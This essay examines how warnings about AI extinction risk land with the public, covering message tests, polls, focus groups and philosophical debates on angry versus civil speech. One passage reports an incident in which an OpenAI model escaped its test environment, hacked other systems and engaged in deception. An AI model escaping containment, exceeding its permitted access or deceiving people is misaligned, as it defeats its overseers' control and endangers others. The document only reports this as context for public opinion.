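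A survey in October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes, which were jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would make the person most likely to take an action such as signing a petition, and which least likely. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

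This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages against one another but can't show whether any of them works. One theme would have come last whether all 18 messages could move every respondent to contact their representative or none could move anyone. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they considered retraining their own responsibility. The winning theme may therefore produce fewer petitions than its score suggests.

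The test also did not compare tones, since its themes differ in what they claim. Its result is compatible with Soares's advice, because someone who warns about extinction may do better to say it plainly even if most people respond better to a warning about jobs. The two sides mainly disagree about whether laws won by talking about other harms would also stop superintelligence from causing extinction. Compulsory safety testing might help, but retraining grants for people who lose their jobs to AI would not.

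Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on psychology to argue that people shut out warnings about extinction. They rely partly on terror management theory, which has weaker support than they suggest, and they acknowledge having no experiments that show the theory applies to AI.

### What people do with an AI warning

Some critics object to extinction warnings because they think the warnings will make people stop caring about harms AI is already causing. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, also quotes their complaint about "fearmongering narratives" and a *Washington Post* article that called the danger "purely hypothetical".

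*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments testing whether warnings about AI's catastrophic risks draw attention away from its present harms. The 10,800 participants were mostly American, and the rest were British. They read five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none.

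The catastrophic headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People did not consistently become less concerned about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which they still thought more likely than a catastrophe. One result hinted that the headlines might distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines thought these harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

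So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people less concerned about other harms. But the critics could still be right about legislatures and newspapers, because a respondent can rate every harm as serious, while a legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose.

In another experiment, a master's student gave 1,200 Americans either no article or one of three articles explaining how AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article focused on the dangers, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised both people's sense of the risk and their support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. Of those who read it, 9 percent rated the risk of extinction as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

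The hopeful article had the highest average support for regulation by a federal agency, though the differences between the three articles could easily be due to chance. Its readers found it more credible than the frightening one and were more likely to think that regulation would work. This resembles the findings on efficacy in health campaigns, but the student controlled only which article people read, not what they believed. There was also only one article of each kind, so the articles may have differed in ways other than tone, and the student warns that the study tested too many outcomes without firm hypotheses. A campaigner could still conclude that the best tone may depend on the request. Fear seems to suit a call to stop, while a call for a regulator may need to include some reason to think the regulator would succeed.

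In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", changes people's opinions. They found little or no effect. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they had 97 other people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from published articles about catastrophic risks. One excerpt compared the power AI may soon have with that of nuclear weapons and urged immediate action "with the clock ticking".

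After reading the packet, people had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The researchers used Bayes factors to compare how well the data fit a change in views and no change. For views on AI's effect on society, the data fit a change about 147,000 times better. A large Bayes factor means that a change almost certainly happened, not that it was large. The result was inconclusive for people's views on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is the central concern of most extinction warnings.

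The loss of confidence in testing could be a problem for campaigners who want governments to require it. Readers who no longer think tests can catch a dangerous system may see less point in requiring them, and may prefer a halt to building such systems. The study included no questions about either policy. It also had no milder packet containing the same claims, so the alarming language, the claims or both could have caused the change.

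#### An evening at Harvard

Soares helped run the most direct test of his own message. In March 2026 he spoke about the book at Harvard for 13 minutes, discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments, and then took questions. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies continued largely unimpeded.

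About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most of the increase came from people who had heard little or a moderate amount about the subject.

| Heard about the subject before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
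| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These people had chosen to attend an evening about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of them already put the danger at roughly even odds or worse. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. There was no comparison group, and people who have just heard an hour of argument may feel they ought to have changed their minds. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left unimpressed, the measured average change would be too high.

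Nobody in the room with little previous knowledge lowered their estimate, although Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction. Two experts lowered theirs. That is too few to conclude much from, though experts may have been better able to use Kestin's counterarguments.

Soares's advice depends on how people respond to a plain statement that AI may kill everyone compared with a softened version of the same claim. None of these studies gave the two versions to different groups of people. A study that did this would be cheap to run, and should include a question about whether the speaker seems to believe what they are saying.

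### An incident that made the danger plausible

In July and August 2026, the American research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants took dial tests, turning a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the script tested in July cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

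Between the two rounds, the full extent of an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, became public. An OpenAI model had escaped the company's closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Conservatives who had seen similar warnings as fearmongering in July now had a real case to think about, and the firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

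The difference makes sense because an executive may have several reasons to talk about catastrophe, but a listener doesn't need to trust anyone's motives to be disturbed by a break-in. The incident makes one step of the argument, that a system might get out of its makers' control and deceive people, much easier to imagine, though it doesn't establish that AI could kill everyone.

The evidence is suggestive at best, because focus groups are small and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't recognise in themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. It also acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, after which participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* themselves. Admitting the resemblance may have helped, since people who had already thought of a film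 no longer had to wonder whether the speaker had noticed it too.

The script covered jobs, data centres and harm to children first, then the break-in, and then extinction. This order is a compromise between Trippenbach's advice and Soares's, because the listener hears about familiar problems first but also hears what the speaker fears most. Engagious didn't try a different order, so nobody knows whether the familiar problems were needed.

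Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants supported the six proposed policies, which included tests by the Department of Energy and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Campaigners who want only those policies may therefore not need to mention extinction, but a ban on superintelligence seems harder to justify without mentioning it.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He had worked there and at OpenAI for three years, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Hansen made much the same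 complaint about glaciologists in 2007.

An hour or two later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine such statements from current and former employees of AI companies. The same week, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction.

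Both posts were blunt, but only Coxon's thread was hostile. When Zeteo published its article on 10 September, the post in which Coxon described his colleagues' fears had about 24 million views and Hubinger's had about 40 million. Coxon's post had twice as many likes. Hubinger had accused nobody, so his warning spread widely without an attack. But his job made the admission newsworthy, and he was replying to a post that had already caused an uproar.

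Zeteo's writers asked what had taken the researchers so long, and wondered whether Hubinger had been too busy with something else to make a plan, since making one was his job. Their complaint was that the researchers had helped to create the danger, so this wasn't tone policing.

#### The charge that doom is a sales pitch

Coxon insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" because many people suspect that it is. They suspect that companies say their products might end the world to make them sound powerful, which appeals to investors. Hoes and Gilardi mention the related criticism that talk of extinction benefits technology companies by drawing attention away from what their products do now. Vance's remark about established companies adds a third version, that these companies want fear to lead to rules that small competitors can't afford to follow.

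Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, answered that he would burn his shares "to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Zeteo's writers asked whether he and his colleagues would still do so once Anthropic had sold shares to the public and made billions.

A possible motive weakens a warning less when the person giving it has more to lose by doing so. Coxon gave up a job. Hubinger kept his, but saying "we do not yet have a plan" could discourage people who are thinking of buying shares. An executive who merely says that AI is astonishingly powerful and must be handled with care gives up nothing. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay a few days later calling on American AI companies to slow down together, and Musk and Altman endorsed it. A slowdown would cost them money, though an agreement among the leading companies might also protect their lead.

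Most of the public doesn't accept the charge that these warnings are marketing. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in a Politico poll of more than 2,000 American adults that month, 26 percent thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. Yet most people also distrust those leaders. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74 percent had little or no trust in them. If the two polls reached similar people, at least 48 percent of Americans distrusted the leaders but did not dismiss their warnings as marketing. These views are consistent, because someone who thinks a company is reckless can easily believe that its product is dangerous.

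### Why the polls can't isolate tone

Politico's poll also found that about two thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) gives the figure as 63 percent. Landymore reports that 17 percent were almost certain, 22 percent saw little or no risk, and 48 percent agreed that development should pause. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says the result came "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". The blunt warnings may have worked, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

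The poll can't isolate the effect of Coxon's tone. It came after a summer of security incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, which would have frightened people however Coxon had put things. Amodei's essay and Hinton's interview also came out at about the same time. There was no comparison group of Americans who saw Coxon resign with a politely worded letter. Even a perfect measurement of opinion on 7 and 14 September would have captured the effect of everything that happened that week, including the fact that an insider had quit.

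Concern was also rising before then. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, compared with 37 percent in 2021. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that in December 2024, 36 percent were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. YouGov (2025) found that this share was 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June.

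The longer trend differs by politics. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Three years of warnings from scientists and executives seem to have had no net effect on conservatives' concern, which fits the July focus groups. Many conservatives are still worried, though. In Politico's poll, 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of destruction, compared with 70 percent of Harris voters.

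Those figures look inconsistent because the questions differ, and the differences are large enough to produce an apparent trend even if nobody's view changed. In early June 2026, 27 percent of voters told one pollster that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In September, 63 percent saw at least a moderate chance that it could destroy humanity, and 73 percent told Quinnipiac they were concerned that it could threaten human survival. Both Hubinger and someone who put the chance at 15 percent all summer could have answered "not likely" to the first question, "moderate" to the second and "very concerned" to the third.

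In September, Quinnipiac repeated one question from March and found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. So the summer's incidents and the September warnings barely changed how people thought AI would affect them personally. They may have changed opinions about extinction much more, but a question about daily life wouldn't measure that.

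### Worry without priority

The 27 percent figure comes from a poll by the magazine The Argument, which surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues, and that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

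That leaves about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and also ranked AI at the top, or around 7 percent of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, between 5 and 6 percent ranked AI as highly. Rounding makes these figures rough, but people who thought AI would probably end humanity seem to have been hardly any more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue. About two thirds of the voters who ranked AI at the top didn't expect extinction, and were presumably worried about something else, such as jobs.

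Trippenbach and colleagues argued that fear of extinction was widespread but had not made AI a political priority. This is better evidence for that argument than their own message test, because here fear of extinction and the priority people give AI are almost unrelated. Other themes would not necessarily do better. In Seismic's own 2025 survey of five countries, most people were concerned about AI's effects on jobs and relationships but still ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment.

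Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger from AI will stay theoretical until people see it in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls showed that ending the constitutional right was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI a priority in the same way. Extinction itself would come too late for that, although a smaller disaster might make people act in time.

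Voters may also leave AI off the list because they can't see how their vote would affect it, which is again the problem of efficacy. Many may believe in extinction less firmly than their survey answers imply, since ticking "likely" takes a few seconds and commits them to nothing.

Polls since then have mostly asked what people want done about AI, not how much it matters to them compared with other issues. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share at 64 percent in October. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in late October that over half of voters opposed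 companies building superintelligence.

There was already a similar majority in April, before the incidents and the resignations, when YouGov (2026) found that 75 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI. Voters can also agree with a pollster without giving anything up, but in an election they have to weigh AI against prices and health care.

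## The case against demanding civility

Even if gentle warnings persuade more people than harsh ones, listeners may have no right to demand gentleness. The best-known arguments against such demands come from people who were fighting racism, and philosophers have since developed them in detail.

King (1963) wrote *Letter from Birmingham Jail* in reply to eight white clergymen who had appealed for "law and order and common sense". They wanted Black residents of Birmingham, Alabama, to stop supporting civil rights demonstrations and take their cause to the courts and local leaders. King wrote that he had almost come to see the white moderate as a bigger obstacle to freedom than the Ku Klux Klan. He described the moderate as "more devoted to 'order' than to justice", someone who says he shares the protesters' goal but objects to their methods and keeps advising them to wait for a better time.

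Negotiation had already failed. Birmingham's merchants had promised to take down their humiliating racial signs, and the protesters had suspended demonstrations in return, but the signs had stayed up. King answered the charge that peaceful protests provoke violence by comparing it to condemning a robbery victim for having money.

King was defending marches and sit-ins, not harsh words. He promised the clergymen an answer in "patient and reasonable terms", and he thought Malcolm X's fiery speeches would bring Black Americans nothing but grief. He had also postponed the Birmingham demonstrations until after an election so that nobody could use them to cloud the issues. Citing him for the view that a speaker can ignore timing or effect would therefore be a mistake. He objected to people who accept that a grievance is real and then discuss only how the victims are pursuing it.

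In *The Uses of Anger*, Lorde (1981) told a women's studies conference that her response to racism was anger, and that fearing her anger would teach her listeners nothing. A white woman had asked her not to speak too harshly, and Lorde wondered whether the real obstacle was Lorde's manner or "the threat of a message that her life may change". This can sometimes be tested. If a council member says a heat scientist's letter is too frightening to discuss, the scientist can send the same figures in a plain table. If the council member ignores the table too, the objection was probably not to the tone.

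### Who sets the terms

On the APA Blog, MacLachlan argues that people who police tone claim authority over the conversation, knowledge and feelings. They make their own comfort the rule that both sides must follow. By saying the discussion would go better without the anger, they imply that the anger contains no information and that an angry person is a less reliable witness. They also decide that their discomfort matters more than the speaker's grievance.

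MacLachlan argues that tone policing is objectionable because the people who do it offer no reason beyond their own feelings. A sceptic might see a double standard in telling white people "this isn't about you" while forbidding them to tell others to calm down. She replies that the request to white people comes with a reason, for instance that the discussion is about what racist schooling does to Black children.

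Requiring people to speak calmly also favours those with the least at stake. A council member with air conditioning can discuss heat deaths more calmly than a man whose mother died in the last heatwave, and listeners may mistake the council member's calm for good judgement.

But a listener's feelings are sometimes a good reason to ask for a calmer tone. A listener who says "My father used to shout at me, and I can't think when people shout" deserves consideration from most speakers. MacLachlan's argument works better against listeners who have power over the speaker, or who would find any version of the message uncomfortable.

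Demands for calm can also produce the behaviour they are meant to prevent. Bailey (2018), in *On Anger, Silence, and Epistemic Injustice*, describes an "anger-silencing spiral" in which a listener asks an angry speaker for a softer voice. The speaker, feeling unheard, repeats the point more heatedly. The listener takes the heat as further proof that the speaker is unreasonable and asks again, more firmly. The speaker may well end up furious, but this is poor evidence against the original complaint, because people get angrier when nobody answers them, whether or not their complaint is good.

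The spiral can start before anyone is angry. Listeners who expect Black women to be angry may hear anger in a perfectly even voice, which Bailey calls tone vigilance. Some speakers respond by holding back some of their anger in the hope of being heard. Bailey writes that when she did this, it almost never restored her credibility. Her evidence is experience and testimony, which shows that softening can fail but not how often. In the experiment on vaccine blogs, though, removing the insults made the post more convincing.

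### Srinivasan's argument

In 1965 the writer James Baldwin debated the conservative editor William F. Buckley at the Cambridge Union on whether the American dream had come at the expense of Black Americans. Buckley agreed that their situation was "dastardly" but said that a bitter insistence on past wrongs would not help them. He warned that his side would fight if it came to a confrontation. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) asks what is wrong with telling victims of injustice that their anger only makes things worse. She grants, for the sake of argument, that it often does.

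1. To be angry about something, and not just disappointed, is to see it as a wrong. The anger is apt if someone really did wrong, the angry person knows this and is angry because of it, and the anger is in proportion.
2. Whether anger is apt doesn't depend on its effects. If an unfaithful lover says "don't get angry, it will only make me cheat more", the prediction may be accurate, but it has no bearing on whether the anger is deserved.
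3. Apt anger has a value of its own, because it is a way of appreciating how bad an injustice is. Srinivasan compares it to appreciating something beautiful, which is different from merely knowing that it is beautiful.
4. When apt anger would do harm, the victim therefore has reasons both for it and against it. A critic who says that victims must always stay calm has to explain why the harm always matters more.
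5. Having to choose between apt anger and improving one's situation is a second injustice on top of the original one. Srinivasan calls it affective injustice.

She accepts that giving up anger may sometimes be the best way for victims to do some good, but she insists that it is a sacrifice and that people who recommend it should recognise this.

The third step is the easiest to doubt. Srinivasan imagines someone who holds all the right moral beliefs and acts on them but feels nothing about injustice, and says this person is missing something. A sceptic could answer that only the actions matter. Srinivasan replies that the same scepticism would cast doubt on anything people value for its own sake, including truth and knowledge. Paytas (2022) argues that aptness can't vindicate anger.

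Srinivasan also argues that for most people, a raised voice and a grimace are part of being angry, so a critic who tells Baldwin he may feel angry but not show it is allowing him very little. Training can teach people this restraint. Before the Birmingham protests, King and his colleagues held workshops in which they asked themselves whether they could take blows without hitting back. But such discipline is hard to acquire alone. In the interview *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2026), Srinivasan adds that apt anger is most often counterproductive where no organised movement exists to direct it.

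### Whether anger does more harm than good

According to the counterproductivity objection, people should not express anger, even when it is apt, because doing so makes matters worse. Its best-known contemporary advocate is the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. In its strongest form, the objection is that angry speech makes its targets defensive, drives away possible allies and invites retaliation, even when victims have every reason to be angry. Anger may also impair the speaker's judgement. The philosopher Glen Pettigrove cites psychological research in which angry people were quicker to notice hostility than other features of a situation, and less responsive to evidence against their views.

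When angry speech backfires, it also harms people other than the speaker. Suppose a furious speech makes the council 5 percentage points less likely to open cooling centres that would save 100 lives a year. On average, that speech leads to five more deaths a year. It is hard to believe that feeling and showing the right emotion matters more than five strangers' lives. Lepoutre defends angry speech in *Rage Inside the Machine*, but he accepts this point. He writes that if rage really would have made Abraham Lincoln fail to abolish slavery, then caring about justice plausibly required Lincoln to hold his temper.

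Defenders of anger often dispute the claim that it is counterproductive. Srinivasan thinks it naive to suppose that white Americans would have embraced King's vision without the threat of Malcolm X's defiance, and she points out that critics of the suffragettes called them counterproductive too. But nobody can test how white Americans would have responded to King without Malcolm X, and a list of successful movements leaves out the angry ones that failed. The experiments on disruptive protest had mixed results, so they don't support a general claim by either side.

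A stronger reply is that anger does harm largely because of how listeners choose to respond to it. Buckley spoke as if a violent white reaction were a fact that Baldwin had to accept, while counting himself among the people who would fight. Advice to avoid a danger is suspect when it comes from someone who could remove the danger. The reply doesn't work against a bystander who can't control how others behave. Srinivasan gives the example of an American who advises a Palestinian student not to show anger about Gaza because the government might deport her. Srinivasan grants that the advice may be kind and practical, but counts it as part of the injustice the student faces.

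#### What listeners can learn from anger

Lepoutre's own reply is that angry speech can teach an audience something. Calmly saying "this is unjust and I am angry about it" informs people about the speaker's state of mind. Speaking angrily can also make the audience feel some of the anger, because people unconsciously imitate one another's voices, faces and postures. Lepoutre argues that this anger then directs their attention to whatever might make a situation unjust, much as fear makes someone walking home notice the empty street, the broken lamps and the footsteps behind them.

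Anger can also help people recognise a wrong that they have no word for. Carmita Wood was distressed and indignant about a male colleague's persistent advances but couldn't say exactly what was wrong with them. She and other women talked through such experiences together and developed the concept of sexual harassment.

Lepoutre's main example is Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery and gave speeches that roused audiences to fury. After hearing the first of them, the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison wrote that he had never hated slavery so intensely and that its outrage was "far more clear than ever". Douglass also described how anger had changed his own view. After he learned to read, he came to hate slavery itself, not only slaveholders' cruelty, so kind treatment could no longer make up for his lack of freedom.

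Anger can also mislead people. A demagogue can spread anger at immigrants the way Douglass spread anger at slavery, and audiences often can't tell in advance which anger is apt. Lepoutre answers that people also abuse calm argument, with false statistics and bogus expertise, and nobody proposes to ban it. He wants angry speech to supplement calm speech, not replace it. He concedes that an angry audience may be slow to take in what calmer speakers say, but thinks angry speech can still be worthwhile when most people have overlooked a grave injustice.

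The argument is more convincing about allies than about opponents. Garrison was already an abolitionist, and he didn't say exactly what he had come to see more clearly, so Lepoutre describes Douglass's own anger in detail. The studies of contagion that Lepoutre cites mostly concern automatic imitation, which should be stronger in a lecture hall than in print. In the Swiss experiment on car emissions, an angry face made people feel that the campaign threatened their freedom, which is not what Lepoutre hopes they will learn.

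### Refusing a claim and misjudging a person

In *Anger, Moral Address, and Claimant Injustice*, Tanesini compares anger to a speech act, such as giving an order. To be angry with someone is to demand that they admit a fault. She imagines Camilla, who is angry because her partner always expects her to cook. One evening the partner feels guilty and makes dinner without saying anything. Camilla may still be angry, because her partner hasn't acknowledged the fault or her right to complain about it.

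On this view, "I can see you're angry" can be infuriating because it treats a demand as a report about the speaker's mood. Dismissing the speaker as ranting does the same. When prejudice leads people to treat a group's apt anger this way repeatedly, the group's members lose some of their ability to hold others to account. Tanesini, following the philosopher Vanessa Carbonell, calls this claimant injustice.

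She thinks calls for civility often contribute to it. People tend to regard the manners of privileged groups as civil, a quarrel about manners can distract from the original complaint, and a request to tone it down puts the listener's hurt feelings ahead of the speaker's injury. She doesn't endorse abuse and accepts that calls for civility may sometimes be appropriate.

Tanesini also distinguishes anger from contempt. An angry person objects to something the target did and wants it put right, whereas a contemptuous person has given up on the target. "You've had these figures since March and done nothing" is angry, and the council can respond by admitting the delay and opening the cooling centres. "You cowards" is closer to contempt, and it is unclear what response would satisfy the speaker. Her argument is therefore a much better defence of blame than of insults.

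In *The Errors and Limitations of Our "Anger-Evaluating" Ways*, Cherry examines how people judge anger. She imagines a resident of Smallville watching two protests on television. New Yorkers are marching against racial discrimination, and the viewer thinks they are too angry and will only put people off. Then people from Smallville march about unemployment, and the same viewer thinks they have a right to be angry and that somebody may finally listen.

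Cherry explains part of this with Adam Smith's account of sympathy. An observer can share a stranger's grief at once, but tends to find a stranger's anger alarming until they know its cause. The Smallville viewer knows about the closed factories but not what happened to the New Yorkers, and more information could correct that ignorance. Policing anger is worse because the evaluator doesn't want the information. In Cherry's account, people who police anger object to it simply because it is anger, dictate the terms on which they will listen, and care more about their own discomfort than about what caused the anger.

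People can criticize anger without dismissing those who express it. Martin Luther King Jr. sometimes thought anger was a strategic mistake, but he listened to angry Black Americans and didn't try to silence them.

Cherry concludes that people should usually listen to an angry complaint before judging it, and that if they must judge something, they are better at judging what angry people do. Her example also suggests that anyone about to object to a tone should ask whether they would object to it from their own side. This applies to campaigners too, since the viewer approved of his neighbours as hastily as he condemned the New Yorkers.

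### From injustice to danger

All these writers mainly defend people who are angry because someone has wronged them. But many people who sound an alarm aren't angry. A volcanologist who shouts at a village to evacuate, for example, is not accusing anyone.

Alarm can be apt too, since fear fits danger much as anger fits a wrong, but alarm requires less certainty than anger. People can be right to be alarmed about events that will probably never happen. A 10 percent chance that a building is on fire is a good reason to shout, whereas a 10 percent chance that a colleague stole your wallet is not a good reason to be furious with them, because they are probably innocent.

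Tanesini contrasts anger and fear by what they communicate. An angry person is frustrated until the target admits fault, whereas a frightened person signals danger and isn't frustrated if others don't become afraid. That may be true of someone who just looks frightened, but someone who deliberately raises an alarm will be very frustrated if everyone stays seated. They want people to leave, though, and don't need an apology.

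| Premise in the defence of anger | Does it hold for alarm? |
|---|---|
| The feeling can be right regardless of its effects | Yes, if the danger is grave and likely enough |
| Showing it can draw attention to something listeners have missed | Yes |
| A listener who won't engage until the tone changes owes a reason | Yes, and the listener may be in danger too |
| The speaker can demand an admission of fault | No |
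| Having to hide it adds to an injustice | Only if someone has unjustly caused the danger or unjustly dismisses the speaker |
| The speaker may have reason to show it even if it does harm | Rarely |

Someone who speaks angrily about a past atrocity can achieve something even if nobody listens, by bearing witness to it. An alarm is meant to get people out of danger. Screaming may be a fitting response to a fire in a theatre, but it fails if it makes people less likely to leave. The objection that a harsh tone is counterproductive is therefore much stronger against alarm than against anger, provided that the critic is right about the effects. A critic who has no evidence about them is only guessing, and if the guess is wrong, people could die because someone kept quiet.

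Many warnings combine alarm with anger because someone is causing the danger. The accusation in such a warning needs its own argument. Bertram (2019) notes in *Haters gonna hate* that people need an independent theory of morality to judge whether anger is apt. A forecast that heat will kill three hundred people a year, for example, doesn't prove the moral claim that the council is to blame for some of those deaths.

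#### Four people who sound an alarm

Nearly every argument above applies to someone from a low-lying island whose country has emitted very little carbon dioxide and whose home now floods at high tide. Other people's emissions are doing the damage, the governments that could reduce it have been promising to act for decades, and "wait" can mean "never" for an island as it did for King. The island's diplomats may also have to stay polite to the countries whose emissions are flooding it, because they need those countries' money. This is close to what Srinivasan means by affective injustice. The main difficulty is deciding whom to blame, since billions of people contributed and most of them had few alternatives.

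A sixteen-year-old in a rich country has a weaker version of the same case. She will live with more of the warming than the adults deciding how much to allow, and she can't vote. King thought a law unjust if it bound a minority that had been denied any vote on it. But everyone was once too young to vote, and she has also benefited from cheap energy. Her best claim may be against adults who explain her anger by her age, as in "She's just an anxious teenager." Srinivasan makes a similar objection to bigots who treat a woman's anger as a symptom of her character without asking whether she has a reason for it.

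Rising temperatures don't wrong a climate scientist more than anyone else of the same age and nationality, but the scientist may still have to hide warranted alarm to keep people's trust. Srinivasan allows that affective injustice can involve sadness or despair as well as anger, and is open to limiting it to cases where listeners treat the emotion unjustly. Under that limit, most climate scientists wouldn't count as suffering it. A reader who can't check a forecast and is wary of an agitated expert is using tone as evidence, which isn't prejudice. The treatment is unjust if the reader trusts an agitated man but not an equally agitated woman, or if officials punish a scientist for an accurate warning.

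The arguments apply least to a well-paid AI researcher who warns of extinction. Such a person shares the danger with everybody else but has prestige and a large audience. Millions of people saw Jacob Coxon's posts accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with lives. If the accusation is true, his anger is apt, because imposing a grave risk on people without their consent wrongs them even if nothing happens. But he had worked for both companies, so the public has a better claim to an apology than he does and could reasonably demand one from him. A junior researcher who would lose a visa by speaking out is more like Srinivasan's student, at least in relation to the employer.

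A researcher's privilege weakens only the complaint that a demand for calm wrongs the researcher; it doesn't make ignoring the warning reasonable. A listener who says "I'll think about extinction when you stop being so gloomy" may do the researcher no injustice, but is still using the researcher's manner to decide whether to look into a threat to their own life and the lives of people outside the conversation.

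## The case for civility, and what a warner owes the audience

Even when a listener is wrong to ignore a rude warning, the speaker may also have been wrong to be rude. Several philosophers who know the case against demanding civility still defend civility, but they mean quite different things by it.

### Four defences

In 2000 the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun argued that civility is the display of respect, tolerance or considerateness. You can respect a neighbour without showing it, but being civil means showing it through shared conventions, such as letting the neighbour finish a sentence. On Calhoun's account, social consensus also sets the limits of civility, so people may owe a civil answer to a view they find morally intolerable if their society treats it as open to debate.

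But a society's conventions can be unjust. In Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), the colonial code of manners required Black people to humble themselves in public, and the authorities punished those who refused. MacLachlan (2020) points out in *Risks and Temptations* that even in fairer societies, people judge rudeness by the treatment they are used to. A council member who is used to deference may hear plain disagreement as an insult. Calhoun explains well why manners matter to people, but a critic of the conventions needs another standard for deciding which ones deserve obedience.

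The political theorist Teresa Bejan asks for much less. In *Mere Civility* (2017), a summary of her book for The Immanent Frame, she discusses seventeenth-century quarrels over religion, when Maryland banned seventeen offensive names, including "Puritan" and "popish priest". Thomas Hobbes wanted people to keep quiet about divisive subjects, and John Locke wanted them to disagree gently and charitably. Roger Williams, who founded Rhode Island, thought many of his neighbours were badly wrong about God and told them so, but he tolerated them and kept arguing with them. Bejan calls his practice mere civility. It permits contempt but requires people to "keep the disagreement going, no matter how disagreeable", as she put it in an article quoted by the University of Oxford.

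Locke left it largely to the offended person to decide what was offensive, which would give every listener a veto over a warning. Under Williams's rule, the heat scientist may call the council cowards and the council may call the scientist a crank, but the scientist still has to turn up and answer questions, and the council still has to discuss the deaths. If a council member walks out over the word "cowards", the council member has been uncivil, not the scientist.

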